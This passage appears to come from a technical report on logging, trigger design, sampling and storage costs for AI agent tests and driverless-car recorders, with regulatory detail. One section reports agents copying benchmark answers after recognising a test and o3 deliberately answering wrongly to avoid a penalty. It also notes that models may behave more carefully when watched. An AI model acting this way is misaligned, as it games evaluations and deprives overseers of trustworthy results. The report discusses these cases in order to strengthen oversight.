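The usual score is pass^k, and the team set k at five. For each task, the score estimates the probability that an agent would succeed in five out of five attempts. To calculate it, testers divide the number of ways to choose five successful attempts by the number of ways to choose any five attempts, then average the results over all the tasks. The measure penalises unreliability heavily. An agent that succeeded in nine of its ten attempts at a task would score 126/252, or 50 per cent, for that task.

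The team looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. For failed runs, they gave two language models the instructions, the trace, the agent's answer and the answer key, and asked whether the agent had really been wrong. They then checked all 50 tasks by hand and found that half were faulty. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the airline's policy; eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one task, for example, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

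Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Agents therefore averaged only about 1.6 per cent on the faulty tasks, so half of the benchmark measured almost nothing about their ability. A team at Amazon had separately reviewed the benchmark and reached the same judgement on 41 of the 50 tasks, which makes the main finding more credible. But the corrected score could be too high. The instructions for the automated review excluded successful runs, so it would have missed any error that let an agent pass when it should have failed.

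The team also asked whether a good score predicted good customer service. In the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the policy, they counted how often each agent granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant one. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large enough to be a concern when choosing between the two.

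Both findings depended on logging nearly everything. The team could recognise a faulty task only by comparing the agent's actions with the policy, the database results and the answer key. If the logs had lacked the database results, an agent that accurately reported a wrong flight date from the database would have looked like an agent that had invented one.

### When replay can replace stored outputs

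If replay reproduces a run exactly, the developer can store what is needed to repeat the run and discard most of the output. For a simulated drive, that means storing the scenario, the software version, the settings and the random seed (the number that starts the software's random number generator). The developer also has to keep a working copy of the simulator. Running a sample of drives twice is a sensible check before relying on replay, because programs that run in parallel can finish in a different order and change the result.

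Language models often fail this check. A model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

A language model may not produce the same output when it is given the same input again, because computers round the results of additions. A machine that kept only three significant digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it worked from left to right, but as 101 if it added the two small numbers first. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a server may add numbers in a different order when it processes a request in a batch with others. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two closely matched tokens the model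 selects, and each token influences the ones that follow.

Storing the seed doesn't solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the random choice of tokens, while the other requests in the batch depend on who else is using the server. Sending requests one at a time isn't always enough either. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) attributes further differences to caching, in which the server reuses its earlier work on prompts that begin the same way. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

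*The Great Pretender* (2026) measured how often outputs repeat on a commercial service. The researchers sent each prompt ten times at temperature zero and compared the answers. The exact-match rate was 98.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Repeatability also depended on the prompt, so these figures may not apply to other tasks.

Even the higher rate is a problem for agents, which may call a model dozens of times in one run. If each call had a 98.5 per cent chance of repeating exactly, independently of the others, a run of 50 calls would repeat in full only about 47 per cent of the time. Many differences would be harmless changes in wording, but a single different tool call could change everything after it.

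Developers who run their own models can reduce the problem. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes specialised software that produces identical outputs in repeated runs, even when the batches change. Customers of a hosted model usually have less control. OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different answers over time, and it supplies a "system fingerprint" that helps customers track changes. The fingerprint is worth logging, but customers can't use it to restore an earlier version of the service.

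For most agent tests, then, the log needs every model output and tool result. Developers can feed the stored outputs back through the surrounding software, for example to see whether a new policy check would have blocked the email. They can also return to one point in the trace and sample the model's next step a hundred times. This shows whether the original decision was typical, though it doesn't recover that decision. Token probabilities also help show this, where the supplier provides them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared them across different processors and batch sizes, and found that probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. A logged probability close to 1 therefore suggests that rounding did not determine which token the model chose.

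Another limit of replay is that it can test a new version only until that version acts differently from the old one. If the new driving software brakes earlier than the old version did, the recorded images no longer match what the car's cameras would have recorded. If a new model calls a different tool, the log contains no result for that call. From that point on, the developer needs a simulation or a fresh test.

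### What the rules require

Under Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, the technical documentation for high-risk systems must include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. An investigator can then question whoever signed them, but the annex doesn't specify how detailed the logs must be.

California's rules for road tests are much more specific, and they changed in 2026. Companies previously had to report disengagements, the occasions when a test car left autonomous mode. In the year to November 2025, permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The disengagement reports did not cover simulation or vehicles with deployment permits.

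California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced on 28 April that new regulations replace disengagement reports with narrower ones. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, manufacturers must file monthly reports of each time a test driver took over because of a system failure that affected the driving, giving the time, location and cause in language that a non-technical person can understand. Manufacturers must also report miles driven, driverless cars that became stuck, and hard braking. These duties begin 120 days after the regulations take effect.

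The regulations also require each test car to have a separate mechanism that saves sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in autonomous mode. The mechanism must save the data in a form that nobody can overwrite, and the manufacturer must keep it for three years. The department can ask for similar data about a system failure, including camera footage, the car's speed and the automated system's commands.

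The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. The criticism is fair, because a company with cautious drivers could look worse than one with reckless drivers. A weakness of the new measure is that the manufacturer decides whether a takeover followed a system failure. If a driver brakes for a cyclist while every component is working normally, the manufacturer might classify the takeover as precautionary. An auditor could challenge that decision only if the manufacturer logged every takeover, including those it didn't report.

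The reports on hard braking also leave gaps. They cover only roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, so they omit a car that brakes hard for a cyclist on a 25-mile-per-hour street. They also cover only braking that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and cuts the speed by at least 3 metres per second.

US state laws on frontier AI (the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train) require less. New York's RAISE Act originally went further. An early State Senate version required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to replicate the testing, and to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The law as first signed also required developers to record and keep test results, according to the National Law Review.

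New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removed large developers' duty to keep detailed test records by repealing the original article and replacing it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and any developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years. California's SB 53 requires the same kind of transparency report, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison of the two laws, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

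The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the developer must keep the audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. However, the Act's audit provisions set no retention period for records of the tests behind the report, and an auditor cannot inspect a trace that the developer has deleted. Developers who want to be able to defend their test results will need to keep more records than these state laws require.

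### What a clean test log cannot show

A system can have a substantial failure rate even if a complete log of its tests contains no failures. If each run has probability *p* of a serious failure, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians use as an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence. After 300 runs without a serious failure, the email agent could still fail in about 1 per cent of cases, or 100 times a day if it handled 10,000 emails a day. California requires 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for ordinary cars. With no collisions over that distance, the upper limit would be about one collision every 17,000 miles.

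This calculation also assumes the test resembles deployment. Real customers may be more persistent than simulated ones, and managers may read emails more carefully during a trial because they know someone is watching. A software update also weakens the evidence, since the log records the old version's decisions.

Models can also recognise that they are in a test. Kirgis and colleagues describe web-browsing agents that noted in their reasoning that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and then copied the answers. They also cite work by Schoen and colleagues (2025), in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a high score would bring a penalty. These examples show that a model can take the assessment into account when it decides what to do, but not how often models recognise tests.

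The opposite change would be harder to notice. If a model recognised a test and behaved more carefully than usual, its log would look exactly as its developers hoped. The reasoning text might reveal this, but if it doesn't mention the test, that is only weak evidence that the model failed to recognise it, since the models in Anthropic's experiment often failed to mention hints that had changed their answers. Developers can at least make the test harder to recognise by removing obvious clues, such as an almost empty mailbox or customers with invented-sounding names. They should also keep the full traces, so that reviewers can later search for signs of recognition and compare the agent's behaviour in the test with its behaviour among real customers.

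## Recording in deployment: permanent records, triggers and samples

After release, an operator can seldom keep a full trace of every run, and nobody knows in advance which runs will matter. A deployment log therefore needs three layers. The first is a set of small records that the system always keeps, such as the time a car's automated system took control. The second is detailed data that the system saves around a trigger, such as a collision. The third is a random sample of runs, which the system keeps in full whether or not anything went wrong.

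| Layer | Driverless car | Email agent | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent records | Changes of control, system failures, detected collisions | Emails sent, approvals, blocked attempts, changes of permission | Who or what acted, and when | Most of the reasons, and any event the designer did not list |
| Triggered detail | Images and vehicle data from the seconds around a collision | Full trace of a run with an error or a blocked action | How a failure unfolded, if it fired a trigger | Failures that fire no trigger |
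| Random sample | All data from randomly chosen stretches of driving | Full traces of randomly chosen runs | Common behaviour, including faults nobody foresaw | Almost every rare event |

The three layers together still miss some incidents. A cyclist might complain that the car forced her off the road without touching her. The permanent records would show that the automated system was driving, but no collision trigger would have fired, and a small random sample would almost certainly have missed it.

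### Permanent records in UN Regulation No. 185

UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving, provides for the first two layers. It applies to cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Annex 8 contains the rules on the DSSAD, the recorder for automated driving.

GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* divides the data into time-stamped events and time-series data. A time-stamped event is a short entry that records when something happened, such as the activation or deactivation of automated driving, a fallback response to a problem, or an exit from the operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions that the system can handle). Chen and Hynd add severe failures of the sensors or the vehicle, and the start of an emergency manoeuvre.

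Entries like these take up little space, so the recorder can keep them for every trip. For the car that turned right and hit a cyclist, they would show that the automated system was in control and when it detected the collision. If the system started an emergency manoeuvre, they would also show how long before the impact it started. They would not show whether the cyclist was visible earlier.

Separate entries are more useful than combined ones because they show the time between events. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for the UK Department for Transport, Chapman (2022) recommends one entry when a vehicle leaves its operational design domain and another when it begins a manoeuvre to reach a safe state. An investigator can then measure how long the vehicle continued in conditions it was not designed for before it began the manoeuvre.

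According to the draft guidance on the regulation, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the times of activation and deactivation should be available on the vehicle's display, subject to data protection rules. All DSSAD data, whether on the vehicle or elsewhere, should be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard.

The regulation is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum approved it at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, and UN News then expected it to take effect in roughly a month. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, sets a slower timetable. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force after six months, around the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. It will not apply from that date in a country that has objected or has announced that it does not intend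 to apply it yet. Manufacturers can reasonably design to the text now, but it would be inaccurate to call it binding before it enters into force.

### How a ring buffer and a trigger work

A recorder that started when a collision happened would miss the preceding seconds, which are needed to explain the cause. A ring buffer continually overwrites its oldest data, so it holds those seconds without storing the whole trip.

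If a camera takes ten images a second and the buffer has 100 slots, the recorder puts the first 100 images in slots 1 to 100, in order. It then goes back to slot 1 and replaces the first image with the 101st, and so on. From then on the buffer always holds the latest ten seconds, and it needs no more memory after ten hours of driving than after ten seconds.

Meanwhile, a separate program checks many times a second whether a trigger condition is true. For a collision, the condition might be that an airbag has deployed, a bumper sensor has detected an impact with a pedestrian, or the car's speed has changed more abruptly than braking could explain. When the condition becomes true, the program marks that moment as time zero. The recorder copies the 70 images from the previous seven seconds into permanent memory, adds the next 70 as they arrive, and locks the record so that later images cannot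 overwrite it.

The recorder needs only 70 images from before the trigger, but the buffer in this example has 100 slots because detection and copying take time. If the program takes half a second to recognise the collision and the recorder takes another second to start copying, a 70-slot buffer will have overwritten the first 15 images. The designer must also decide how to handle a second trigger during the first recording. If a car hits a cyclist and then a parked van five seconds later, the recorder must make either one longer record or two overlapping ones. A recorder that ignores triggers while it is busy would lose the end of the second collision.

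Severe crashes can also damage the recorder or the sensors that should trigger it, as Chapman notes. A recorder can reduce the risk of losing data by saving the seconds before the impact without waiting for the seconds after it, and by having its own backup power. Session notes published by GlobalAutoRegs show that the UN working group agreed on wording for power and communication failures in February 2026 but left fire-resistant storage unresolved.

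The same method works for a software agent. The software around the agent can hold the last 200 steps in memory and save them when a person halts the run, a policy check blocks an action or a tool returns an unexpected error. Steps are often a better unit than seconds, because an agent may wait an hour for approval and then take ten actions in a minute.

### Seven seconds on each side

Time-series data are repeated measurements over a period, such as the car's speed ten times a second. Under No. 185 they include vehicle dynamics and sensor information recorded around a triggering event. An early version of the annex did not specify whether camera images were mandatory. The working group agreed that they should be, and a correction UNECE published in April 2026 set the recording period as 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced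 in the draft* (2026) confirms that the final version in June included changes to the data-recording specifications.

TRL, the British company that proposed the minimum dataset, had recommended up to 10 seconds on each side. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 97 metres in seven seconds and 139 metres in ten. Seven seconds would be enough for the version of the cyclist's case in which the car detected the cyclist four seconds before the collision and requested braking one second before it.

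A seven-second record could be too short if the car was waiting at the junction. The cyclist might have been in plain view nine seconds before the impact and then passed behind a parked van. The record would begin with the cyclist already hidden, and an investigator might excuse the software for failing to anticipate someone it had detected. A ten-second record would cover this case but not all others. California's rule for test cars requires sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision.

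The seconds after the trigger also matter because they show whether the car stopped and stayed there. Rules for ordinary event data recorders tend to require shorter recordings. In 2026 the UN groups agreed on an interval from 2.5 seconds before the trigger to 0.3 seconds after it for rollovers and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Subgroup on EDR* (2026), 2.5 seconds before and after it for automatic emergency braking.

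The number of measurements per second also affects what an investigator can reconstruct. In talks on the ordinary recorder in March 2026, industry representatives objected to the burden of recording ten times a second, while regulators wanted that rate for accident reconstruction. The working group chose ten readings a second over two. A car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1.4 metres between readings at the higher rate and 7 metres, more than the length of most cars, at the lower rate. The higher rate is easy to justify for a record that lasts only a few seconds.

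### Disputes over triggers

A trigger can fail by firing when nothing important has happened or by not firing when something has. Precision is the share of its firings that correspond to important events, and recall is the share of important events that make it fire. If a fleet has 100 dangerous encounters and a trigger fires 300 times, 80 of them for dangerous encounters, its precision is about 27 per cent and its recall is 80 per cent.

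Chapman uses this distinction to compare triggers based on harm that has already occurred with triggers based on signs of danger. Airbag deployment has high precision, though hitting a kerb or debris can also set off a crash trigger. Its recall is poor for minor collisions. Signs of danger cover many more situations but are weaker evidence that anyone was at real risk. Chapman strongly recommends using both, and most current disputes are about how much a compulsory recorder should rely on signs of danger.

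**Time to collision** is the time two road users would take to collide if both kept their present course and speed. A car 12 metres behind a cyclist and closing at 8 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. A trigger could save data whenever this time fell below a threshold, so a car that stopped centimetres from a cyclist would leave a detailed record.

The European Commission proposed a trigger of this kind for the DSSAD in November 2025 and submitted two more papers on it in December, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. CLEPA and OICA, which represent parts suppliers and vehicle manufacturers, had submitted a position paper on 31 October. SAE, an engineering standards body, sent suggestions on thresholds.

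The threshold is hard to set. Chapman observes that suitable values vary with the vehicle, the territory and the type of road. Two cars may approach each other in their own lanes, each at 14 metres per second, and pass safely. Yet when they are 42 metres apart, a calculation that uses only the distance between them gives a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Using their predicted paths would avoid this false alarm, but the trigger would then depend on predictions that may themselves be wrong.

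Either calculation also requires the car to have detected the other road user. If the software never detects the cyclist, it has no distance to calculate, and the trigger does not fire in the case investigators would most like to examine. A time-to-collision trigger is therefore more useful alongside an impact sensor than in place of one.

In March 2026, the subgroup on ordinary recorders postponed time to collision to a later stage. OICA and CLEPA later suggested recording it for emergency-braking events, from 0 to 5 seconds in steps of 0.1, in a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs. This is a sensible partial solution for ordinary recorders. Emergency braking triggers the recording, so nobody has to agree on a time-to-collision threshold, and investigators still learn how close the vehicle came to a collision. The proposal leaves out dangerous encounters in which the car did not brake.

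The argument for recording **near misses** is mainly statistical. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy* points out that early fleets are likely to be small and confined to limited areas, so they will have too few collisions to compare their safety. It proposes seven categories of event, from collisions and near-collisions down to breaches of road rules. The UK submitted a paper on near misses to the UN working group in January 2025.

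The working group concluded in March 2026 that the concepts and the contribution of near-miss records to safety needed clarification, and it left the subject to a second phase. Japan and the European Commission had already submitted proposals for that phase in January and February, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the group scheduled it for a meeting in Berlin from 6 to 8 October 2026.

The group's caution is reasonable for a compulsory rule. If one manufacturer counts a gap of one second as a near miss and another counts two seconds, the difference between their totals will reflect their definitions more than how their cars behave. But a manufacturer doesn't need an international definition for its own log. It can choose a threshold, record which one it used, and change it as engineers learn which encounters are worth examining.

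Event data recorders in lorries and buses can use triggers such as sudden deceleration, the vehicle's last stop and the activation of safety systems. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA argued that all three are unreliable signs of a crash. They consider sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger for a recorder that must store time-series data over several months. They would accept a detected collision combined with either a signal from the airbag system, if the vehicle has one, or a new independent trigger.

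Physics supports part of their argument. If a 20-tonne lorry at 50 kilometres per hour hits a stationary cyclist and bicycle weighing 90 kilograms together, the impact slows the lorry by only about 0.2 kilometres per hour. A 2-tonne car would slow by about 2 kilometres per hour. A deceleration trigger in a lorry therefore responds almost entirely to braking, and drivers or automated systems brake hard for many reasons.

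The same calculation gives a reason to keep the hard-braking trigger. If the collision barely changes the lorry's motion, hard braking may be the only sign that the lorry's recorder can detect. Without that trigger, recording the collision would depend on whether the "detected collision" trigger can register an impact with a cyclist. The manufacturers also have an interest in the outcome, since they would pay for the extra memory.

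As a compromise, the recorder could lock data from detected collisions and put data from hard braking in a separate area, where new records replace the oldest. False alarms would then overwrite only other hard-braking records. The operator would still have to retrieve a hard-braking record before later ones replaced it.

### Events that leave no detailed record

All these triggers respond to something that the vehicle measures, so they all miss some events, including hazards that the system handles well. If a child steps towards the road and the car slows gently in good time, no trigger fires, and engineers have no detailed record. They need such records to judge failures. When a car brakes late for a child, they need to know whether the same software usually slows in time or has avoided earlier collisions only by luck.

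The other part is harm that no sensor registers. A wing mirror may brush a cyclist who falls after the car has passed, or a cyclist may swerve to avoid the car and hit a wall. Both look like ordinary driving in the car's data. Similarly, the email agent may send an email that passes every check and has a manager's approval, but discloses something about a customer that it should not have. Every tool reports success, and the first sign of harm is the recipient's complaint the next day.

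Better thresholds can't solve this, but people can act as triggers. A passenger could press a button to report a dangerous manoeuvre, a remote supervisor could mark a moment for review, and the operator could save a run after a complaint. Chapman counts reports from passengers and other road users as signs of danger, but warns that they may be subjective and biased. A report therefore shouldn't be treated as proof, but the data is still worth saving.

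A report is useful only if the data still exist when it arrives. A passenger's button needs only a buffer of a minute or two, but a complaint the next day needs one of at least a day. An operator could use two buffers, one for detailed sensor data kept for seconds and another for a few small images per second kept for a day or more. For the email agent, the operator could keep every full trace for a short period and then delete those that no rule, complaint or random draw had marked.

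### What a random sample can catch

Random sampling is the only layer that doesn't depend on anyone recognising an event. It can catch a hazard that the system handled well or a leak that no check detected, but only if such events happen often enough to appear in the sample.

Let *p* be the sampling rate, or the chance that the system keeps any given run, and let *k* be the number of runs in which some fault occurs. The chance of missing the fault in one run is 1 − *p*. If the system decides independently for each run, the chance of missing it in all *k* is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of keeping at least one occurrence is

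1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a fault occurs 50 times and the sampling rate is 1 per cent, the chance of keeping at least one full trace of it is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5 per cent, so the operator will probably have none. The fault would have to occur about 300 times for that chance to reach 95 per cent.

| Sampling rate | Chance of keeping a single occurrence | Chance of keeping at least one of 50 | Occurrences needed for a 95% chance |
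|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 299 |
| 5% | 5% | 92.3% | 59 |
| 10% | 10% | 99.5% | 29 |

How long that takes depends on the traffic. If the email agent handles 10,000 runs a day and a fault affects one run in a thousand, the fault occurs about ten times a day, and a 1 per cent sample reaches the 95 per cent level after about 30 days. If the fault affects one run in a million, the same sample takes about 82 years. Sampling is therefore a sound way to find common faults, but it is almost useless for investigating a particular incident.

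The formula counts runs because the system keeps or discards each run as a whole. If an agent makes the same mistaken query fifty times in a single run, the chance of keeping any of them at a 1 per cent rate is 1 per cent, not the 39.5 per cent that applies to fifty separate runs. Even when the system keeps the trace, somebody still has to notice the fault in it.

Recordings of a car's trips may be too long to keep whole. The operator can sample short stretches, such as one minute in every hundred, chosen at random, and *k* is then the number of sampled stretches in which the fault occurs. The operator should choose the minutes unpredictably, because a car that always saved the first minute of each trip would record itself leaving the parking space but nothing later in the trip.

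### Deciding at the start or the end of a run

For software agents, the operator can decide before a run begins whether to keep its record (head sampling), or wait until the run finishes to decide (tail sampling).

To decide at the start whether to record a run in full, the software draws a random number before the agent takes its first step. If the number is below the sampling rate, the software records everything. Otherwise, it records only the permanent entries. The software never has to produce or hold detail for the other runs, which saves computing resources and reduces the amount of personal data collected. Since the outcome cannot influence the choice, the sample is representative of normal operation, but it contains failures only in proportion to how often they occur.

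Software that decides at the end of a run whether to keep its trace holds the full trace in temporary storage until then. It then applies rules such as "keep every run with an error, a blocked action or an email to a new outside address". In the email case, where a policy check blocked the first draft, this rule would have kept the trace, while a 1 per cent sample chosen at the start of runs would almost certainly have lost it.

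To gain this advantage, the system must record everything first and discard most of it later. A crash may also destroy the temporary storage before the software decides whether to keep the trace, so records of the most severe failures are the most likely to be lost. An agent that works continuously for weeks may have no clear end at which to decide. The software can address both problems by saving the trace as soon as a rule applies and by dividing long runs into sections that share an identifier.

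End-of-run rules are a kind of trigger and have the same blind spot, so it makes sense to combine them with random sampling. If the email agent's operator keeps a random 1 per cent of 10,000 daily runs and its rules select another 150, it will have about 250 full traces a day. The log should record why the system kept each trace and the sampling rate at the time, because a collection made up mostly of selected failures would otherwise make the agent seem to fail more often than it does.

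### One decision for the whole run

An agent's run usually passes through several components, such as the software that runs the model, the database service and the mail service. Each may have its own logging settings, often because different teams or suppliers operate them. If three components each record a random 10 per cent of runs independently, the chance that all three record a given run is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

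The chance that at least one of the three components keeps its part of a run is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 per cent, so an auditor would find fragments of more than a quarter of the runs but a complete trace for only one in a thousand. For a given run, the log might contain the database query and the sent email but nothing about what the model read in between. The operator would still be paying to store 10 per cent of each component's data, which is enough space for complete traces of about 10 per cent of the runs.

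The operator should therefore make a single decision for each run and apply it everywhere. In the simplest design, the first component decides and attaches the decision to every request it passes on. If the agent hands a task to another agent, the second agent receives the decision with the task.

Components can also choose the same runs to record without communicating. Each applies the same mathematical function to the run's identifier to get a number between 0 and 1, and keeps the run if the number is below 0.1. If the mail service can record only 5 per cent of runs, it keeps those with numbers below 0.05, which the other components also keep. The identifiers must come from a source that the agent cannot control, since an agent that could choose its own identifier could avoid being recorded.

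Deciding at the end of a run whether to keep its trace takes more coordination, because every component has to hold its part of the trace until the decision arrives. The operator also has to specify what happens if it never does. Keeping the data for a day is safer than discarding them at once, because a missing decision may mean that the run failed.

### Halts and changes of permission

Operators should record every halt and every change of permission, whatever sampling rate they use for other events. A halt occurs when a person or a safety mechanism stops the agent. If an agent were halted three times in a year and the operator sampled halts at 1 per cent, there would be a 97 per cent chance that the log contained none of them. An auditor could not then tell from the log whether the agent had ever been halted.

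An agent's permissions can change between runs. For example, an administrator might give the email agent access to the whole customer database while the agent is idle. A system that recorded only events in sampled runs would miss this change.

These entries need a route to permanent storage that is separate from the sampling software. Otherwise, an engineer who lowered the sampling rate to save money could remove them by accident. A halt should also trigger a save of the detailed steps before it. The permanent entry shows that somebody stopped the agent, but an investigator will also want to know what the agent was doing at the time.

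## What storage costs and how long to keep records

How much an operator has to leave out of a log depends partly on what a full one would cost. Once the system deletes old records as fast as it adds new ones, the volume in storage is

stored volume = runs per day × data per run × fraction kept × days retained.

Keeping only a sample of runs, or only those that set off a trigger, saves storage but misses some incidents. Reducing the data stored per run can save as much space without losing information, so it is worth trying first.

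### Storing an agent's context once

A language model usually keeps no memory between calls, so an agent's software sends it the whole context (instructions, emails, query results and earlier replies) every time. Suppose a run of the email agent has 200 model calls, and each adds 2 KB to the context. The first call sends 2 KB, the second 4 KB and the last 400 KB. A log that stores the whole context at every call needs

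2 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 2 × 20,100 = 40,200 KB, or 40.2 MB.

If a run makes 200 calls and each adds 2 KB to the context, a log that stores the whole context at every call is nearly all repetition. A log that stores only the additions needs 0.4 MB, and an investigator can rebuild the context of call 150 by joining the first 150 additions. For a run of *n* equal steps, storing the whole context each time takes (*n* + 1)/2 times as much space, so the saving grows with the length of the run.

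Keeping records of a million runs a day for 180 days takes about 7.2 petabytes (7,200 TB) with the first method and about 72 TB with the second. In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* listed standard storage in a single region at $0.000027397 per gibibyte (1.07 GB) per hour, or about 2 cents per gibibyte per month. The table uses that rate.

| What the log keeps | Data per kept run | Volume after 180 days | Cost per month |
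|---|---|---|---|
| Whole context at every call, all runs | 40.2 MB | 7.2 PB | $134,800 |
| Whole context at every call, random 1% of runs | 40.2 MB | 72 TB | $1,350 |
| Additions only, all runs | 0.4 MB | 72 TB | $1,340 |
| Additions plus a whole copy every 50 calls, all runs | 1.4 MB | 252 TB | $4,700 |

Storing only what is added to the context, for every run, costs about the same as storing whole contexts for a random 1 per cent of runs. It also gives the company a full trace of any run that somebody complains about, which the 1 per cent sample will almost certainly not include.

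Storing only the text added at each call works only if the software never changes earlier text. Some agents shorten a long context by replacing old messages with a summary, and the log must then record the summary and which messages it replaced. If one addition is lost, every context rebuilt from it will also be wrong. Saving a full copy of the context every 50 calls limits the damage, and saving a hash (a short code computed from the text) at every call lets an investigator check that the rebuilt context matches what the software sent.

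Even the most expensive option in the table costs less than half a cent per run. That might be reasonable for an agent that handles loan applications but hard to justify for one that answers questions about opening hours.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

Storage providers also charge for writing data. Google Cloud charges $0.005 per 1,000 write operations for standard storage. If the email agent's software saved each run as one file, a million runs a day would cost $5 a day to write. If it saved each of the 200 additions as a separate file, writing would cost $1,000 a day, more than 20 times the cost of storing the data.

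Small files can also be billed as if they were larger. Several of the cheaper storage classes in *Amazon S3*, AWS's price list for its storage service, bill every file as at least 128 KB, so a 2 KB log entry stored as its own file would cost as much as a 128 KB file. For two of its archive classes, AWS instead adds 40 KB of billable data to each file. Log software should combine entries into larger files before storing them in these classes.

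Archive storage is much cheaper if nobody needs to read the data. Google Cloud's archive rate is about one-seventeenth of its standard rate, but customers who delete a file within 365 days still pay for the full year. With this minimum charge, the 7.2-petabyte log would cost about $16,400 a month. Reading data costs $0.05 per gibibyte, or a fraction of a cent for one disputed run and about $337,000 for the whole log. An operator that discovers a new kind of leak and wants to search every past run could face that bill. It should therefore keep the fields it expects to search, such as recipients and approvals, in a small index in standard storage.

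Sending data to an outside auditor also costs extra. At Google Cloud's rates for most destinations, transferring the 72 TB log over the internet would cost about $7,500, more than storing it for five months. Letting the auditor work where the data is stored would usually be cheaper.

Reviewing the records can cost far more than any of these. The 0.4 MB that one run adds is roughly 65,000 words if it is all ordinary text. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than four hours to read it, so an operator that can afford to store all its traces may be able to read only a tiny fraction of them.

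### Why tests can afford full records

Storing the whole context at every call in a test campaign of 3,000 runs takes about 121 GB, which costs $2.25 a month at the same standard rate, or $270 over ten years. Adding copies of the test databases and mailboxes might multiply the volume by ten, but the monthly bill would still be only about $22.

The repeated contexts are useful in a test because they show exactly what the software sent to the model, including any mistakes it made when assembling the context. A context rebuilt from recorded additions could hide such a mistake, because it shows what the software should have sent. Developers can use the test records to check that reconstruction works before they rely on it in deployment.

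### Continuous recording in a car

A car's sensors produce data much faster than an agent does. For example, an uncompressed image with 2 million pixels and 3 bytes per pixel takes 6 MB, so a car with eight cameras, each taking ten such images a second, would produce 480 MB a second before counting radar or lidar. Actual rates depend on the sensors and on how much the car compresses their data.

If the car drove for ten hours a day, continuous recording would produce about 17.3 TB a day, and storing 180 days of it would cost about $57,900 a month. A recorder that saves 14 seconds around each trigger, as under the UN regulation, would need 6.7 GB per trigger at the same data rate. With one trigger a day, storing 180 days of recordings would cost about $23 a month. Continuous recording would take roughly 2,600 times as much space at any data rate, because it would save 36,000 seconds a day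 instead of 14.

Compressing the images would narrow the cost gap. If compression reduced them to one-fiftieth of their size, continuous recording would cost about $1,160 a month per car. That may be acceptable for ten test cars, but recording a fleet of 10,000 would cost $11.6 million a month.

The car also has to store the data and transfer it. Uploading 17.3 TB a day would take a continuous connection of 1.6 gigabits per second. AWS does not charge for data arriving from the internet, but the fleet's operator would still have to pay for the mobile connection or collect the data at a depot.

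On-board memory is less of a problem for the low-detail buffer that covers late complaints. At three 50 KB images per second, ten hours of driving takes up 5.4 GB, which is less than one 14-second recording at full detail.

### The US rule on event data recorders

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had to balance detail against cost for the event data recorder (EDR) in ordinary cars. Its 2006 rules required an EDR to save five seconds of data before a crash, at two samples a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extends this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. This raises the number of samples for each data element from 11 to 201, counting the sample at time zero. The change applies to speed, accelerator position and braking, and to engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control and steering if the EDR records them.

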